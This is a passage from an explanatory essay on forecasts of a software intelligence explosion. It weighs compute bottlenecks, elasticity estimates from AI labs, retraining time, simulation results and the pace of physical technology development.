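Davidson sets out this objection in order to answer it, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch AI had pointed to a study of American manufacturing that put the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7, which makes r about −0.4. If AI research worked the same way, even a billion brilliant AI researchers could never make software progress more than about six times as fast, and the pace would fall again as ideas became harder to find. Other economic estimates imply caps from about 2 to 100 times.

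Davidson objects that these estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. An intelligence explosion would multiply the labour by thousands or millions. Under the formula, doubling the labour raises output by 33% at r = −1, where extra labour can at most double output, and by 41% at r = 0, where there is no cap. A study of roughly twofold changes can hardly distinguish the two cases.

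### Four laboratories and two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data from AI companies instead of factories. Their data cover 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024 from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Computing became far cheaper relative to wages over that period. A company that can easily replace people with chips should respond by buying many more chips per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should barely change the ratio.

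Their results conflict. When they treated compute itself as the input, the elasticity was 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily replace compute and there is no cap. When they instead counted the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

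The same facts can give both answers. Suppose chips become ten times cheaper, wages stay the same, and a laboratory ends up with 100 times as much compute per employee. Compute per employee has risen by much more than its price has fallen, so the elasticity for compute is 2. But if the laboratory's models have also become 100 times larger, a full-sized experiment now costs ten times as much as before, and the laboratory still runs the same number per employee. It hasn't replaced any of these more expensive experiments with people, so the elasticity for full-sized experiments is 0.

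Whitfill and Wu don't settle which version is right. Allowing for the size of the models completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if compute were the correct input. But the version based on experiments has weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, and they assumed that every company had always kept the same ratio of research compute to training compute. That implies the number of full-sized experiments had never changed, which is close to what they were trying to find out. They also had to estimate many salaries from job advertisements and websites.

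The main question is whether researchers need experiments on large models or can learn enough from small ones. There is some encouraging evidence for small experiments, since OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But predicting how well a known method will work at a larger size is easier than finding out whether a new method will work at all.

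### Davidson's other replies

If small experiments are enough, better software eases the shortage of chips. When training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on a model of given ability, so in practice K grows along with L. In an online discussion, Whitfill accepted that an explosion could then happen even if labour and experiments can't replace each other. Returns would have to be high enough both for reducing the compute that experiments need and for reducing the compute that AI researchers need. But the benefit disappears if a useful experiment needs, say, 1% of the laboratory's chips. Although better software lets that experiment train a stronger model, the laboratory still can't run more than 100 at a time.

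Davidson answers that if this version of the objection were right, software progress would have slowed over the past decade, and it didn't. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of compute. That left enough compute for fewer and fewer experiments near that size, yet software kept improving.

This is his best reply because the evidence comes from AI itself, but it doesn't show what would happen without growth in compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found methods for the main training run had improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales and 1.5-fold at small ones. Some methods apparently help only in very large runs. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might keep finding such methods but be unable to use them.

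Davidson also points out that economic studies measure the effect of adding workers, while AIs doing research would also become smarter and faster. Eight AI researchers surveyed by other forecasters typically guessed that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee. Economists also find values of r closer to 0 over longer periods, probably because firms redesign their work around whichever input is plentiful. A factory might need decades to do this, but AIs that think very fast might need only weeks.

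Davidson thinks r is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that, despite the shortage of compute, better software alone could within a year have the same effect as using 100,000 times as much training compute. Many of his arguments rest on intuition about what brilliant researchers could do, but applying an estimate from factories to AI research also rests on intuition, since the two kinds of work are so different.

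Data could also run short. Developers now improve their data by collecting the best human work and paying experts to produce more. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* concedes that this helps little once AI surpasses the experts, and that AI would then have to make better data from scratch. It expects this to slow an explosion without stopping it, because AI already outperforms humans in some fields after practising on tasks with checkable answers. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, the researcher Tom Reed is more sceptical because an AI would also need data to learn how to do research. Epoch AI's tests suggest that AI's weak point in research is choosing the right question. If so, practising on tasks with checkable answers won't help much.

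### A threshold of 15%

Most of these arguments concern AI that can do all of AI research. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the partial help AI gives researchers today is already enough to make AI progress self-reinforcing. Their test follows one cycle of this feedback loop, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

From past data, they estimate that tripling the efficiency of training software raises a model's score by about seven points. They also estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so the return on research effort is 1. For the loop to sustain itself, a seven-point gain must therefore make research effort at least three times as productive, or about 15% more productive for each point.

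To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. AI didn't clearly help engineers at the start of that period, but Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At that rate, seven points raise productivity by a little over 80%, well short of tripling it. To meet the threshold, the staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

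Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, because it is based on employees' impressions and research depends on more than people's work. On the other hand, 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the rate over those points would have been 19%, above the threshold. They find plenty of evidence that the effect is growing, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their result is good evidence that the loop was, on average, too weak to sustain itself between early 2025 and mid-2026, but it provides little evidence about the newest models.

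A self-sustaining acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes the whole about 1.8 times as efficient, and even cutting its compute use to zero would only double overall efficiency. Amdahl's law therefore applies within the software too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as running models faster, and less with new model designs. Progress might then come in spurts, each ending when AI has little left to improve in the parts it can work on.

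### The time it takes to train the next model

A better way to prompt a model or run it on chips can help the AI researchers the same day. But a better training method helps only after someone has trained a model with it, which takes about three months for a leading system. If every generation took three months to train, there could be at most four a year, however fast the research became.

A developer can get round this by using part of each efficiency gain to shorten the run. If a new method needs an eighth of the compute, the developer can train for the usual time and get a much better model, or train for half the time and still get the equivalent of four times the old compute.

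In the example below, each round of research finds another eightfold gain. Whenever the model's effective compute quadruples, the next round takes half as long.

| Round | Research (days) | 100-day training run | Research (days) | Run that halves each time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 35 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 100 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 100 | 12.5 | 6.3 |
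| 5 | | | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| 6 | | | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Total | 152 | 400 | 197 | 98 |

The laboratory that keeps its 100-day runs needs four rounds of eightfold gains to reach a 4,096-fold gain, which takes 552 days, almost three-quarters of them spent training. The one that shortens its runs needs six rounds of fourfold gains to reach the same total, but takes only 295 days. By the end, it would be training a new model in a day and a half, so even the three days that Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra would be longer than the training run. Extremely short runs may also be impossible, because much of training has to happen in order.

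In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimates that software would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which the developer uses to halve the length of the training run, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

This low figure assumes that developers shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up. Davidson also modelled a sudden start, in which full automation arrives while training still takes 100 days. An explosion that would otherwise take about five months then takes 16 months, or ten months if runs take 30 days. The need to retrain is therefore a strong argument against an explosion within days or weeks, unless AI can improve enormously without a new training run, but a weak argument against one that takes a year or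 two.

### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Thomas Houlden combined these factors in a simulation that draws each uncertain number at random from a range. It starts when AI can replace each researcher with 30 copies that think 30 times as fast. It measures progress against the recent pace, which includes gains from more compute.

| Progress at the recent pace | Chance of fitting it into a year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
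|---|---|---|
| More than 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| More than 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

For comparison, ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, which could barely hold a conversation, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came about three years after ChatGPT.

The forecast depends on four main assumptions. Full automation initially speeds up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a middle value of 8. The return to research is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. Software can still improve by a factor of between 1 million and 10 million billion before reaching its limits. Finally, nobody pauses the work to check that the new systems are safe or to understand what those systems have done.

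Most of the 60% seems to come from the initial jump rather than the feedback that follows. At eight times the old pace, one year would bring eight years of software progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounted for half of recent AI progress, so this equals four years of overall progress, even if the pace never rises again. At their middle values, each doubling of software takes only about 3% less time than the last, and this gain shrinks as software approaches its limits. Compressing ten years of progress into one would require a larger jump or much stronger feedback, so they think it is unlikely.

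The return of 1.2 is also fragile. Davidson and Houlden started from Epoch AI's 1.4 for image recognition and adjusted it five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | Return afterwards |
|---|---|
| Better models are worth more than additional copies | 2.8 |
| Post-training improves too | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines to find new ideas for | 1.7 |
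| The easiest ideas will have gone by 2030 | 1.2 |

Each adjustment is reasonable, but several are little more than guesses. Without the doubling in the first row, the final figure would be about 0.6, and progress would slow after the initial jump.

The simulation also sets r in the compute formula to 0, so it assumes no cap. At r = −0.4, the value from manufacturing, unlimited labour would make software progress less than six times as fast, or less than three years of overall progress in a year. The event that the forecast gives a 60% chance could then never happen through software alone. At r = −0.2, 900 times the labour would still make software progress ten times as fast, or five years of overall progress in a year. The 60% is best read as the chance if compute turns out not to be a serious bottleneck. The overall chance for software alone should be lower, though developers would probably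 also be adding chips, which the simulation ignores.

The simulation may also understate the speed-up because it begins with full automation, although AI is already helping with research. In a version where AI's contribution grows gradually over five years, the chance of ten years of progress in one rises from about 20% to about 30%. That version starts with more room for improvement and a higher return. The gradual growth also makes a sudden jump less likely, because weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements.

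Fully automating AI research would more plausibly bring a few years of progress in one year, starting from whatever models exist at the time, than the results in some faster and slower forecasts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 that AI might plausibly go from human level to far beyond it in days or weeks, which looks hard to reconcile with a three-month training run. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted in 2025 that software alone could bring even a tenfold gain in efficiency before stalling, but that limit would require compute to matter about as much in AI research as machinery does in a factory.

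### From superhuman research to physical technology

Rapid improvement in AI software would not by itself improve factories, medicines or spacecraft. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" within a year or two. (Molecular nanotechnology would build objects with atomic precision.) Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that automated research would quickly make AI far better than human experts. But it objects that people rarely work out how hard the physical technologies would be to develop, and instead assume that enough clever workers could develop them in a couple of years.

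Epoch AI suggests choosing one exactly defined technology, stating how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control, and then estimating how long the job would take. Suppose a new kind of battery needs 20 rounds of work, each with ten weeks of thinking, three of building and five of testing. People would need almost seven years. AI workers who think instantly but need just as many rounds would take about three. If their designs were also good enough to need only five rounds, they would finish in 40 weeks.

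Better judgement alone would cut this job from 360 weeks to 90, while instant thinking alone would cut it to 160. How much time better judgement can save depends on the technology. Physicists can calculate a rocket's path very accurately, so a brilliant designer might need few test flights. Nobody can yet calculate what a new drug will do over ten years in a human body, and even a perfect prediction wouldn't persuade a regulator without a trial.

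Epoch AI shows that careful calculation can identify a feasible technology long before anyone builds it. In 1903 the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, and the first rocket reached space 41 years later. Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites about 19 years before they worked. These cases also show how long it can take to turn the right idea into a working technology. Believers in an intelligence explosion can fairly reply that few engineers worked on rockets for most of those 41 years, and that millions of AI engineers would have succeeded sooner. But they would still have needed workshops, fuel and many failed launches.

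Epoch AI could name only one public attempt at the kind of estimate it wants. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system that an economy with plentiful robot labour could build, and found that its capacity could double within weeks. If it doubled every four weeks, capacity would grow about a thousandfold in 40 weeks, which would change the physical world very quickly.

Binder's estimate starts from an economy that already has plenty of robots, and someone has to build those first, in existing factories with parts from existing suppliers. The robots also have to be able to make everything they use. If they can build panels and frames but not chips, their numbers can grow only as fast as chip factories expand, and a new factory takes years. AI might shorten the delay by designing robots that need fewer or simpler chips. The delay would be longest for the first generation of machines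 and much shorter for later ones, so a slow first few years wouldn't rule out very fast change afterwards.

Epoch AI argues that we can estimate what a superintelligence could do by starting with AI that is easier to imagine, such as a billion workers who are each as good as the best human experts. It is replying to the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, just as a beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves. If those workers could develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion cleverer ones could too. Anyone who thinks those workers couldn't do it that soon, but a superintelligence could, would have to say which further ability would make the difference.
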